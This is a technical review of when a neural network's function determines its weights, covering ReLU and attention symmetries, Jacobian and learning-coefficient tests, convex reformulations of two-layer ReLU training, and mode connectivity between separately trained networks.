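In deeper networks, the exceptions can occur with positive probability. For example, a second-layer neuron that receives two first-layer outputs u and v and computes σ(−u − v − 1) is always zero, because u and v are never negative. Its incoming weights and bias can take any negative values, and its outgoing weights any values at all, without changing the network's function. If the signs of the incoming weights and bias are random, a neuron with two inputs has a one in eight chance of being always zero for this reason, while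 one with 20 inputs has a chance of about one in two million.

In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) define a hidden symmetry as any way to change a network's parameters without changing its function, beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. They prove that every architecture in which no layer is narrower than the input has some parameter settings without hidden symmetries. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the probability of a network having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as the width and the input dimension increase.

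Training can also produce exceptions that random weights would almost never have. The activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons with opposite weights can pass a signal through unchanged. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to reconstruct images and encouraged them to give a mirrored output for a mirrored input. Mirroring the weights in the first and last layers of such a network gives another setting of the weights with the same function. If the usual symmetries account for all settings with the same function, these two can differ only by changes such as reordering neurons and flipping signs. Each first-layer filter must then be its own mirror image, up to sign, or have a mirrored partner.

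The tanh network had approximately this structure. In the GELU network, many filters instead had negated copies, which Shahverdi and colleagues attribute to the benefit of bypassing the nonlinearity when the network must reproduce its input. They also used the best linear map to predict the first layer's response to a mirrored image from its response to the original. The median relative error was 0.029 for tanh and 0.40 for GELU.

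### Recovering a ReLU network

For many ReLU networks, we can reconstruct the weights from the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. The network's function is linear between these boundaries. A first-layer neuron switches along a complete hyperplane, a flat surface w·x + c = 0, whose position gives the weights and bias up to scale. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron.

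David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry in an algorithm that infers a network's architecture and weights from its outputs at chosen inputs. Its main condition, according to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, is that each neuron's boundary must intersect the boundaries of all neurons in the adjacent hidden layers. Stock and Gribonval report that Rolnick and Kording proved the algorithm terminates for almost all parameters but bounded the number of evaluations only for the first layer. Stock and Gribonval also describe an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that recovers a remote model's parameters to floating-point precision from its outputs alone.

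The identifiability theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, places four conditions on every hidden layer:

- The rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, so no hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- Each neuron's boundary passes through the interior of the region that the inputs reach.
- The rest of the network responds to the neuron wherever the inputs reach its boundary.
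- The kinks from later layers never fill a complete hyperplane, which could look like the boundary of a neuron in this layer.

The proof identifies the first layer from its hyperplanes, removes it and repeats the argument for the next layer. Without the second condition, different weights can give the same function. For example, when x is at least 1, σ(x + a) − a equals x for every positive a, because the kink at −a lies outside the input range. The theorem applies only when both networks being compared meet the conditions, so it does not rule out an equivalent network that violates them. It also assumes that we know the function on a region with an interior, which a finite training set never provides.

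Stock and Gribonval ask when finitely many inputs are enough to identify a network's weights. They multiply the weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output. Rescaling a neuron leaves these products unchanged, as it leaves ab unchanged in y = abx. At almost any given input, a small enough change in the weights switches no neuron on or off, so the output changes linearly with the path products. Each input therefore gives linear equations in these products. A finite set of inputs identifies the weights among nearby settings, up to rescaling, if its equations leave no other freedom.

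For one hidden layer of h neurons with d inputs, at most (d + 1)(h + 1) well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the weights locally, up to rescaling, if there are no twins and every neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. With ten inputs, 100 neurons and one output, that is 1,111 inputs. The network has 1,201 parameters, or 1,101 after discounting the 100 rescalings, so the bound is close to one input per remaining parameter. However, the right inputs depend on the unknown weights, and the result does not rule out distant weights that give the same function. The network σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) passes this local test but has such an alternative. Stock and Gribonval also give a network with two hidden layers and no twins whose weights are not determined even locally.

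Even if a network's function determines its weights exactly, networks with nearly the same function may have very different weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that the outputs of some sequences of networks shrink uniformly to zero while any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit. This can happen at any depth if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

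Grillo and Montúfar report that earlier papers have fully characterised the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, including those beyond reordering and rescaling. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses networks with two hidden layers. For deeper networks, theorems cover only some regions of the parameter space, and no complete list of symmetries exists.

### A single attention layer

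A standard attention layer computes the same function if we reorder its heads or apply two invertible matrices to each head, one to the queries and keys and one to the values and outputs. Viet-Hoang Tran and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for almost all weights, these are the only symmetries. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem, which assumes that every weight matrix has the highest possible rank and that no two heads have the same query–key product W_QW_Kᵀ. Under these assumptions, two layers that compute the same function also have the same number of heads.

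The 2026 paper extends this to models that encode the position of each token, the unit of text that a language model processes. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token, which only shifts the inputs and leaves the symmetries the same. Rotary encoding instead rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. We can still rotate and scale each pair separately without changing the function, but Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, no other changes to a head's query and key weights preserve it. With 128 coordinates per head, rotary encoding reduces the number of dimensions along which these weights can vary without changing the function from 16,384 to 128.

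The proof shows that different attention heads cannot cancel each other. If several heads with distinct, nonzero scores add up to zero for every input, then multiplying out the softmax denominators gives a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients that is also zero everywhere. This is possible only if every head's value–output product is zero, much as distinct tanh neurons cannot cancel each other's poles.

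Many language models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. For such a layer without rotary encoding, Nguyen and Montúfar characterise all nearby weight settings that compute the same function. As in the standard case, their result requires full-rank matrices and distinct query–key products. Because a change to the shared keys affects every query head in the group, each group has only one pair of invertible matrices. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates in eight groups, the weights can vary in 262,144 dimensions without changing the function, compared with 1,048,576 if every head had its own keys and values.

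### Stacks of attention layers

These results concern one layer whose input and output we know. In a deep network, we see only the combined effect of all the layers. Nguyen and Montúfar say that a network has compositional identifiability if its function determines the function of each of its parts. They show that the continuous symmetries of such a network are exactly those of its parts. Deep linear networks do not have compositional identifiability, because the product of two matrices does not determine either one.

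*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) establishes how far the function determines the weights of a simplified transformer with one head per layer, no masks and no skip connections. Each layer replaces every token vector with a weighted average of all the token vectors. The function does not determine each layer's value matrix, because we can change coordinates between layers without changing the function. But for almost all weights, it determines each layer's score matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value matrices.

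The proof recovers these quantities one at a time:

1. Make all token vectors equal to some vector m. Averaging then changes nothing, so the output is Lm. Trying different m gives L.
2. Move the tokens apart by a small distance ε. With softmax, the first layer shifts their mean by an amount of order ε² and reduces their separation to order ε³.
3. The second layer therefore shifts the mean by order ε⁶, and the third by order ε¹⁸. Subtract the effects of the layers already recovered, and read the next score matrix from the first term that remains.

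For softmax, the argument requires that L be nonzero and that no score matrix before the last be purely antisymmetric. In some of the cases this excludes, the network's function does not determine all its weights. For example, if the second layer's scores are all zero, it averages the tokens equally, so they all become the same vector. The third layer then averages identical vectors, so its scores don't affect the output and can't be recovered from it.

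Konda's theorem does not cover multiple attention heads, causal masks (which stop a token from using later tokens) or skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), all of which are common in language models. Shahverdi and colleagues point out that skip connections create further dependencies between layers, since setting a block's contribution to zero changes the network's effective depth. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

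### Testing a particular network

Even without a theorem for the whole architecture, we can test whether small changes to a trained network's weights leave its outputs the same. The test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, which has one column per parameter and one row for each output on each test input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes affect the outputs to first order. The functional dimension is the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can give. Grigsby and colleagues estimated it in experiments on random networks.

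For a ReLU network with N parameters and H hidden neurons, rescaling limits the functional dimension to N − H. If the rank reaches this limit, rescaling is the only freedom among nearby settings. If it falls short, there may be a hidden symmetry. Two hidden neurons with one input and an output bias give seven parameters and a limit of five:

| Function | Rank | Other settings, apart from reordering and rescaling |
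|---|---|---|
| σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) | 5 | one, far away |
| σ(x) − σ(−x) | 4 | a continuous family |
| σ(x) + σ(−x) | 4 | none |

The test correctly finds no continuous freedom in the first network, but it cannot detect the distant alternative. In the third network, it indicates a freedom that does not exist. Raising both hidden biases by ε and lowering the output bias by ε changes the output, |x|, only for inputs between −ε and ε. At any fixed nonzero x, a small enough ε has no effect, so the derivative with respect to ε is zero at ε = 0.

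Numerical error can hide directions too. Konda tested a three-layer softmax attention network with 96 weights. Its exact rank was 52, and the other 44 directions were true symmetries. When the query and key weights were small, double-precision arithmetic with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest singular value gave a rank of 40, missing 12 directions that belonged to the last layer. Multiplying all query and key weights by a small factor t shrinks the singular values for the three layers in proportion to t, t⁵ and t¹⁷. Calculating with 120 digits resolved all 52 directions, but the same cutoff would still have discarded those 12.

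The Fisher information matrix gives a statistical version of the test. With independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on the outputs, it equals JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, so it has the same null directions as J. Its positive eigenvalues also show how precisely noisy data constrain the weights. But these eigenvalues are the squares of J's singular values, so a singular value 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest becomes an eigenvalue 10⁻²⁰ times the largest, which is too small for double precision to resolve reliably. Computing the singular values of J directly is therefore safer.

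In another experiment, Konda tried to recover one last-layer weight from a noisy output when all the other weights were known. The function determines this weight exactly, but raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷ increased the relative error from 0.005 to 1.31.

Both matrices also depend on the inputs. In the earlier example σ(x) + kσ(x − 1), k gives a null direction on the inputs 0 and 1, because changing k doesn't change the output at either one. It does change the output at 2, so adding that input removes the null direction. A null direction can therefore appear on the training data even when the function determines the weights, because different functions can agree on those data.

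### The local learning coefficient

The Jacobian and the Fisher information describe only first-order changes in the outputs. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose information matrix can be singular, also accounts for higher-order changes. The volume of parameter settings near a minimiser with loss within ε of the minimum falls roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby settings have a loss almost as low as the minimum.

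For y = wx with the example x = 1, y = 2, the loss is within ε of its minimum when |w − 2| is at most √(2ε), so λ = ½. For y = w²x with a desired output of 0, the loss is ½w⁴, and the range of good settings shrinks like ε^¼. The toy models from the first section give:

| Model and minimiser | Parameters | Jacobian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx, output 2, w = 2 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| y = abx, output 2, a = 1, b = 2 | 2 | 1 | ½ |
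| y = w²x, output 0, w = 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| y = abx, output 0, a = b = 0 | 2 | 0 | ½ |

When a model fits the data exactly under squared loss, λ lies between half the Jacobian rank and half the number of parameters. It equals half the rank if all the null directions come from a smooth family of equally good settings, as along the hyperbola ab = 2. In the last two rows, λ is higher because moving away from the minimiser changes the output, but only to second order.

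Konda calculates λ for attention layers with fixed value matrices and one query and one key coordinate per layer, with all query and key weights set to zero. The attention scores are products of these weights, so the Jacobian with respect to them is zero there. Nonetheless, λ is d/2 for tokens of length d, regardless of the number of layers. The first layer alone has 2d query and key weights, which would give λ = d if they all had independent first-order effects.

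Exact calculations like this are rarely possible for large networks, so researchers estimate λ by sampling settings around the trained one. This single number does not identify which weights are free to change, or show whether distant settings compute the same function. For example, both settings of σ(−x) + σ(x − 1) have λ = 5/2 under squared loss if the inputs cover the whole line. Because λ also depends on the data, it can be low even if the function determines every weight. For instance, λ is 0 when we fit y = wx to the single example x = 0, y = 0.

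## Does a convex form of network training make the weights unique?

Training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay is a non-convex problem, but Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that a convex program has the same minimum value if the network is wide enough. This does not make the weights unique. The convex program can have many solutions, and some of them give networks that compute different functions. Even when it has only one solution, we can reorder the network's neurons or split them without changing the function it computes or the training objective.

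The result concerns a network with m hidden ReLU neurons and one output, where neuron j has incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight a_j. There is no separate bias, but an extra input that always equals 1 does the same job. Training minimises

½‖f(X) − y‖² + (λ/2) Σ (‖w_j‖² + a_j²),

where f(X) lists the network's outputs on the n training examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

### On/off patterns

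A neuron with weights w is on for input x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0. Its activation pattern is a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for each input where it is on and a zero for each where it is off. Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, give an example with the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The first two point in the same direction, so any neuron that is on for one is on for the other. Only four of the eight patterns can therefore occur: all on, all off, only the first two on, and only the third on.

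Let D be the diagonal matrix with a pattern on its diagonal. As long as w produces that pattern, the neuron's outputs on the training data are DXw, which is linear in w. The condition for this is

(2D − I)Xw ≥ 0,

which means that w·x_i is at least zero wherever the neuron is on and at most zero wherever it is off. The vectors that satisfy these inequalities form a cone, since their sums and positive multiples satisfy them too.

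### Building the convex program

We can now rewrite the training problem in four steps:

1. Rescale each neuron so that its penalty is as small as possible. The penalty is then λ|a|‖w‖, because |a| and ‖w‖ are equal.
2. Combine the neuron's weights into one vector, u = |a|w. The neuron adds DXu to the outputs if a is positive and subtracts it if a is negative. Its penalty is λ‖u‖.
3. Merge neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of a by adding their vectors. The sum lies in the same cone and gives the same outputs on the training data. Its penalty is no larger, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.
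4. Give every pattern g two vectors, u_g for neurons with positive a and v_g for neurons with negative a.

The result is the problem of minimising

½‖Σ D_gX(u_g − v_g) − y‖² + λ Σ (‖u_g‖ + ‖v_g‖)

over all vectors that satisfy the cone constraints of their patterns. Both terms are convex, and so is the set of permitted vectors. The penalty adds lengths instead of squared lengths, which tends to set whole vectors to zero, much as the lasso sets single weights to zero. Statisticians call it a group lasso penalty.

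To recover a network, we turn each nonzero u_g into a neuron with

w = u_g/√‖u_g‖ and a = √‖u_g‖,

and each nonzero v_g into a neuron with w = v_g/√‖v_g‖ and a = −√‖v_g‖. Let m* be the smallest number of nonzero vectors in any solution, which is never more than n. A network with at least m* neurons can reach the minimum of the convex program, but a narrower one cannot.

The earlier argument that reordering makes the loss non-convex does not apply to the new variables. Each neuron's vector goes into the slot for its pattern and sign, so reordering the neurons does not change these variables. The neurons can be ordered differently only when we convert a solution back into weights.

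### Inputs at 1 and −1

ICLR Blogposts' *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* explains the method with one-dimensional inputs at 1 and −1. Suppose the desired outputs are 2 and 1, respectively. A neuron σ(wx) is on only at 1 if w is positive and only at −1 if w is negative. The other two patterns, on at both inputs and off at both, require w to be zero.

The two useful patterns give the columns (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are linearly independent. If p and q are the network's outputs at 1 and −1, the problem splits into two parts:

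½(p − 2)² + λ|p| + ½(q − 1)² + λ|q|.

With λ = 0.5, the only solution is p = 1.5 and q = 0.5. The corresponding network has one neuron with w = a ≈ 1.22 and another with w ≈ −0.71 and a ≈ 0.71. A two-neuron network therefore has exactly two optimal settings, which differ only in the order of the neurons. With three neurons, we can also split one neuron into two. The weights are thus unique up to permutation and splitting. All these networks compute 1.5σ(x) + 0.5σ(−x), so the function is unique at every input, including those outside the training data.

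In *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, Eshima and Yamada (2026) solve the same problem for any one-dimensional data with positive and negative inputs. In every optimal network, the squares of the positive incoming weights and the squares of the negative incoming weights each have a fixed sum. Each outgoing weight has the same absolute value as its incoming weight. If both sums are nonzero, the set of optimal weights for a network with 100 neurons has 98 dimensions. Without weight decay, it has 198.

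A strong enough penalty makes the weights unique. In our example, if λ is at least 2, the only minimiser has every weight equal to zero. Eshima and Yamada prove a similar result for wide networks with inputs of any dimension, when weight decay is strong relative to the factor that scales the network's output. In their experiments in this regime, stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero but Adam and AdamW did not, so training may not reach the minimiser even when it is unique.

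### The optimal polytope

With more patterns, the convex program may have infinitely many solutions. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) describe all of them in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*. As in the lasso, every solution gives the same fitted values ŷ.

The direction of each vector is also fixed. If two solutions gave u_g different directions, their average would have the same fitted values. But the average of two vectors with different directions has a length smaller than the average of their lengths, so the penalty would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

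Only the lengths can vary. Let z_g be the outputs on the training data of the neuron for slot g when its vector has length 1, with a minus sign if it belongs to a v_g. The solutions are then all the lengths c_g ≥ 0 for which

Σ c_g z_g = ŷ,

where the sum covers the slots that at least one solution uses. These equations and inequalities define a polytope, which may be a single point, a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

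Mishkin and Pilanci prove that the convex program has exactly one solution if and only if the vectors z_g in this sum are linearly independent. If they are dependent, we can start from a solution that uses all the slots and shift some length between them without changing the fit. When the convex solution is unique, the network is unique up to permutation and splitting. The converse can fail if a neuron with weights w has w·x_i = 0 for some example x_i. The neuron then fits two patterns, so the convex program can divide its length between two slots in many ways, all of which give split versions of the same neuron.

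### Optimal networks that compute different functions

*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) gives a small example with several optimal functions. The inputs are √3 and −√3, both target outputs are 1, each neuron has a bias that is included in the penalty, and λ is 0.1. Every optimal function equals 0.95 at both inputs.

One optimal network has a single neuron that is on for both examples and outputs a constant. Another has two neurons, each on for only one example. With vectors of length 1, these three neurons would output (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) on the training data. The first list is the average of the other two, so the uniqueness condition fails. The penalty does not break the tie, because either network needs a total length of 0.95. Any mixture of the two is optimal as well:

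| Optimal network | Output at ±√3 | Output at 0 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equal mixture, three neurons | 0.95 | 0.71 | 2.65 |
| Two neurons | 0.95 | 0.48 | 4.35 |

No reordering or splitting can turn one of these networks into another, because those changes preserve the function.

The solutions of the convex program form a straight line segment, along which the lengths of the three vectors run from (0.95, 0, 0) to (0, 0.475, 0.475). A vector of length c becomes a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights both have size √c. In weight space, the segment therefore becomes the arc of the ellipse A² + 2B² = 0.95 with A, B ≥ 0, where A is the weight size for the constant neuron and B is the size for each of the other two. Averaging the lengths at the two ends of the segment gives the equal mixture, which is also optimal, but averaging the weights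 there gives a network that outputs only 0.475 at the two training inputs.

The tie depends on the exact positions of the inputs. With inputs at ±1, only the one-neuron network is optimal, and at ±2, only the two-neuron network is. Kim and colleagues conjecture that data sets with several optimal functions have measure zero, so continuous random data would almost never produce one. Near-ties are much more common. With inputs at ±1.7, the one-neuron network is the only optimum, with a penalised loss of 0.0975, but the best network with two neurons, each active on one example, reaches 0.0988. Very different functions can therefore be near-optimal even when the optimum is unique.

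### Minimal networks and pruning

Mishkin and Pilanci call an optimal solution minimal if no other optimal solution uses only some of its nonzero vectors. A solution is minimal exactly when its neurons' outputs on the training data are linearly independent. The minimal solutions are the corners of the polytope, and no other optimal solution uses exactly the same slots as a minimal one. A minimal network has at most n neurons, because each neuron's outputs form a list of n numbers, one per training example, and more than n such lists are always linearly dependent.

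The condition leads to an algorithm that removes neurons from an optimal network without raising the loss. We first merge any split neurons. Then let q_j be the list of contributions that neuron j makes to the outputs on the training examples:

1. Look for numbers β_j, not all zero, for which Σ β_jq_j = 0. If there are none, the network is minimal.
2. Let β_k be the number with the largest absolute value, and multiply each neuron's contribution by 1 − β_j/β_k. To do this, multiply its incoming and outgoing weights by the square root of that factor.
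3. Neuron k now has a factor of zero, so remove it and return to the first step.

No factor is negative, and the total output does not change because the β-weighted sum is zero. The penalty does not change either, because otherwise a small step along the same dependence, in one direction or the other, would lower the penalty of an already optimal network.

In the equal mixture of the earlier example, the three neurons contribute (0.475, 0.475), (0.475, 0) and (0, 0.475). The first contribution is the sum of the other two, so β = (1, −1, −1), whose entries all have the same absolute value. If we remove the first neuron, the other two double their contributions and we get the two-neuron network. If we remove the second instead, the third disappears too and we get the one-neuron network. Both networks are minimal, so a minimal network is not necessarily the smallest optimal one. Mishkin and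 Pilanci show that all minimal networks have the same size if the data meet a further regularity condition, which this example violates.

To prune beyond this point, they choose the β_j by least squares to minimize the change in the outputs. On several small classification tasks and two tasks made from CIFAR-10 images, this method kept test accuracy higher than removing neurons at random or those with the smallest weights or gradients.

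### How width changes the optimal set

The convex program includes a slot for every pattern, but a network with m neurons can use at most m of them. If m is small, the network therefore cannot represent some parts of the polytope. In the example with inputs at ±√3, a network with one neuron has exactly one optimal setting. With two neurons, the split versions of the constant neuron form a continuous arc, while the two-neuron network and its reordered copy are isolated points. With three neurons, a path of optimal settings connects any two optimal settings.

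Kim and colleagues call the general version of this the staircase of connectivity. It depends on m* and M*, the sizes of the smallest and largest minimal networks. The result assumes a strictly convex loss and a penalty weak enough that the optimal weights are not all zero.

| Number of neurons | Set of optimal settings |
|---|---|
| m* | finitely many points |
| at least m* + 1 | some settings are joined by a path |
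| M* | not connected, with at least one isolated point |
| at least M* + 1 | no isolated points, and every setting is connected to its reordered copies |
| at least m* + M* or at least n + 1 | one connected set |

With 1,000 training examples, 1,001 neurons are therefore always enough to connect the whole set. Kim and colleagues also prove that, at that width, a path leads from any setting to any global minimum without the loss ever rising. Gradient descent may not follow such a path. In the example above, where n + 1 is 3, some runs with three or five neurons got stuck at worse settings, while others reached different optimal functions.

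### Exact fits with the smallest weights

As λ tends to zero, the optimal networks of a sufficiently wide model approach minimum-norm interpolators, which fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible penalty. The minimum-norm solution is unique for least squares, but not always for ReLU networks.

Kim and colleagues construct a data set of five one-dimensional examples for which six neuron directions are optimal. Each direction gives a list of five outputs, one per example. Six such lists are always linearly dependent, and here the dependence gives a continuous family of networks that fit the examples exactly and have the same penalty. The training inputs run from about −7.6 to 1.7. At x = −20, the networks at the two ends of the family predict 20 and about 36. Gradient descent with ten neurons and a small penalty found several of the functions in this family.

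An earlier theorem by Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion guarantees a single interpolating function for one-dimensional inputs if the penalty includes the biases and the network has an unpenalised linear term, known as a free skip connection. Kim and colleagues show that all of these conditions matter. In their five-example data set, the function is not unique when the network has no skip connection. They also construct data with two-dimensional inputs for which the function is not unique even with a skip connection.

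### Too many patterns, and deeper networks

The number of patterns limits how often anyone can solve the full convex program. If X has rank r, Pilanci and Ergen bound this number by

2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 1,000 examples, the bound is 2,000 patterns if r is 2, but about 5 × 10²¹ if r is 10. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that far fewer patterns are possible if the weights are sparse.

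In practice, researchers usually draw random vectors w and keep only the patterns they produce. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) shows that stationary points of ordinary training correspond to optima of such reduced convex programs, so these optima may be worse than the global one. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses sampled patterns and notes that the optimum stays the same under mild conditions.

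Even then, the full program can have several solutions when the reduced program has only one. In the example with inputs at ±√3, a sample that contains only the pattern with both examples on would give the one-neuron network as the unique solution. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that reduced programs almost surely have a solution that is unique up to permutation and splitting if the data come from a continuous distribution and two other conditions hold. Each of the p sampled patterns must be on for at least pd examples, where d is the number of inputs, and no pattern may have both a positive and a negative neuron as candidates for the solution. With 100 patterns and ten inputs, every pattern would have to be on for at least 1,000 examples.

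Deeper networks need changes to the architecture or the penalty for an exact convex form. Zeger and Pilanci explain that the same duality method gives only a lower bound on the minimum loss of a standard deep network, even a linear one. The bound is exact for parallel networks, which sum the outputs of many separate deep networks. For three layers, an explicit convex program exists if the penalty applies to the products of weights along paths through the network instead of the sum of squared weights. Kim and colleagues show that the first-layer weights of optimal three-layer parallel networks with a cubic penalty can point in only finitely many directions. Researchers have also found convex forms for some convolutional and attention layers, but these results do not show that an ordinary deep transformer has unique weights.

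### Same fit, different predictions

If the loss is strictly convex in the predictions and the network has at least m* neurons, all optimal networks have the same fitted values and the same sum of squared weights. In narrower networks, even the fitted values can differ. For example, if the inputs are 1 and −1 and both desired outputs are 1, a single neuron without a bias can be active for only one input, and fitting either one gives the same loss.

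A solver can return the same network every time even when the optimum is not unique. In Zeger and Pilanci's experiment forecasting trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange, the validation errors of networks trained with gradient methods varied across five random starts, while a convex solver gave consistent results. The solver may have reached the same one of many solutions each time. We can make the choice explicit by selecting the solution with the smallest sum of squared lengths ‖u_g‖² and ‖v_g‖², which is always unique. In the example with inputs at ±√3, this rule gives all three neurons a length of about 0.32, and the network's output at x = 0 is 0.63. Unlike gauge fixing, this convention selects one function from several that differ away from the training data.

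The choice of optimal network can have a large effect on accuracy. Mishkin and Pilanci trained two-layer ReLU networks on ten small classification data sets, then searched each optimal set for networks with different properties. The gap in median test accuracy between the best and worst networks was at least 20 percentage points on four of the data sets. On a data set about colic in horses, median accuracy ranged from 59 to 85 per cent. They found the most accurate network by minimising the error on the test data, so 85 per cent is not a fair estimate of the method's accuracy on new cases. But all of these networks were optimal on the training data, so training loss could not be used to choose between them.

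## Do separately trained networks learn the same solution?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed normally end with different weights. Some of this difference may not affect what the networks compute, because the same neurons can appear in a different order. Researchers therefore match up the neurons before comparing weights. They also compare what the hidden layers represent, which algorithm the networks carry out, and how they behave on unfamiliar data. Two networks can be the same by one of these comparisons and different by another.

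### Lining up the neurons

To match the neurons of networks A and B, we can run both on the same examples and calculate the correlation between each neuron of A and each neuron of B. We then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose neuron 1 of A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two neurons of B, and neuron 2 of A has correlations of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing the most similar neurons first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

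Matching neurons between two networks is an assignment problem. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,100 possible orders, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. Another version of the method compares the neurons' weights instead of their outputs, so it needs no data.

After reordering B, we move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measure the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

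L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1 − t)L(θ_B).

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. In the earlier |x| example, if two runs learn the neurons σ(x) and σ(−x) in opposite orders, the barrier between them is 1. Swapping the two neurons in one network makes the weights identical and removes the barrier.

In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues connected independently trained networks with curved paths of low loss. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint of the straight line between such networks often has a very high loss. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that loss can stay low along the straight line if both runs branch from a shared early checkpoint. In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that even fully independent runs end in one nearly convex region of low loss, once we reorder their neurons suitably.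 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues provided evidence for this in 2023 by searching for a suitable order and finding low-loss straight lines, as *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) recounts.

The conjecture is compatible with the earlier proof that permutations make the loss non-convex, because that proof averages a network with reordered copies of itself, while the conjecture applies to only one copy of each network.

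Two networks can have a barrier of zero between them and still compute different functions. For example, the least-squares solutions for the duplicated predictor have no barriers between them, but they can make different predictions on new inputs.

### Matching attention heads

Reordering is not enough to align two transformers, because invertible matrices can also change the weights inside each attention head without changing the head's function. Tran and colleagues first pair the heads of the two models by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which the invertible matrices leave unchanged. They then search for the matrices that bring the weights of each pair as close together as possible.

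The second step matters because averaging two settings with equal products can change the product, as in the model y = abx. In tests on six-layer models, pairing the heads alone left 41 to 96 per cent of the original barrier, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Both steps together left about 7 to 12 per cent.

In those tests, Tran and colleagues replaced and retrained only the first attention layer, so the models still shared most of their weights. They also found low barriers in most cases when they retrained all the attention layers. When they retrained whole models, they found low barriers only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text datasets, they found none, even after trying many head orders and seeds.

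*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports more success with large models, using a method that adjusts both models towards a shared path. The method made linear interpolation work between independently trained vision and language models with up to about a billion parameters. It uses only changes that preserve each model's function, so a low-loss line between the adjusted models is strong evidence that the originals are connected up to symmetry. A failed search is weaker evidence against a connection because, as Tran and colleagues point out, nobody can generally certify that an alignment is the best possible.

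### Making neurons keep their places

Another approach is to design the network so that its neurons are not interchangeable. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study layers whose weight matrix is

F + D ⊙ W,

where W contains the trainable weights and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are the same in every run. In one such design, D is a mask of ones and zeros that disables some of each neuron's trainable weights, and F puts fixed random numbers in their place. Derek Lim and colleagues had proved in 2024 that reordering neurons is no longer a symmetry if every neuron has a different mask.

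However, Bürgin and colleagues found that different masks alone do not make runs agree. Suppose the inputs are (u, 0.1u, v, 0.1v), where u and v are two signals. Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. Neuron 1 can read u with a weight of 1, but needs a weight of 10 to read v at the same strength. The reverse is true for neuron 2, so weight decay favors using neuron 1 for u and neuron 2 for v in every run. If the inputs were (u, u, v, v), either neuron could read either signal with a weight of 1, so different runs could assign the signals differently even though the neurons still had different masks.

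On images of handwritten digits, the barrier between unaligned networks stayed high when the fixed weights were all zero, but large fixed weights removed most of it. They also lowered the barrier in a deeper network for colour images, though by less.

The effect also depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained layers of 64 neurons with large fixed weights on synthetic data. Training accuracy halfway between two runs was 6.1 percentage points lower than at the ends when the data varied in 32 independent directions, and 46.4 points lower when it varied in only two. In two dimensions, many of the 64 neurons have nearly the same fixed response, so they can swap roles with little effect on performance.

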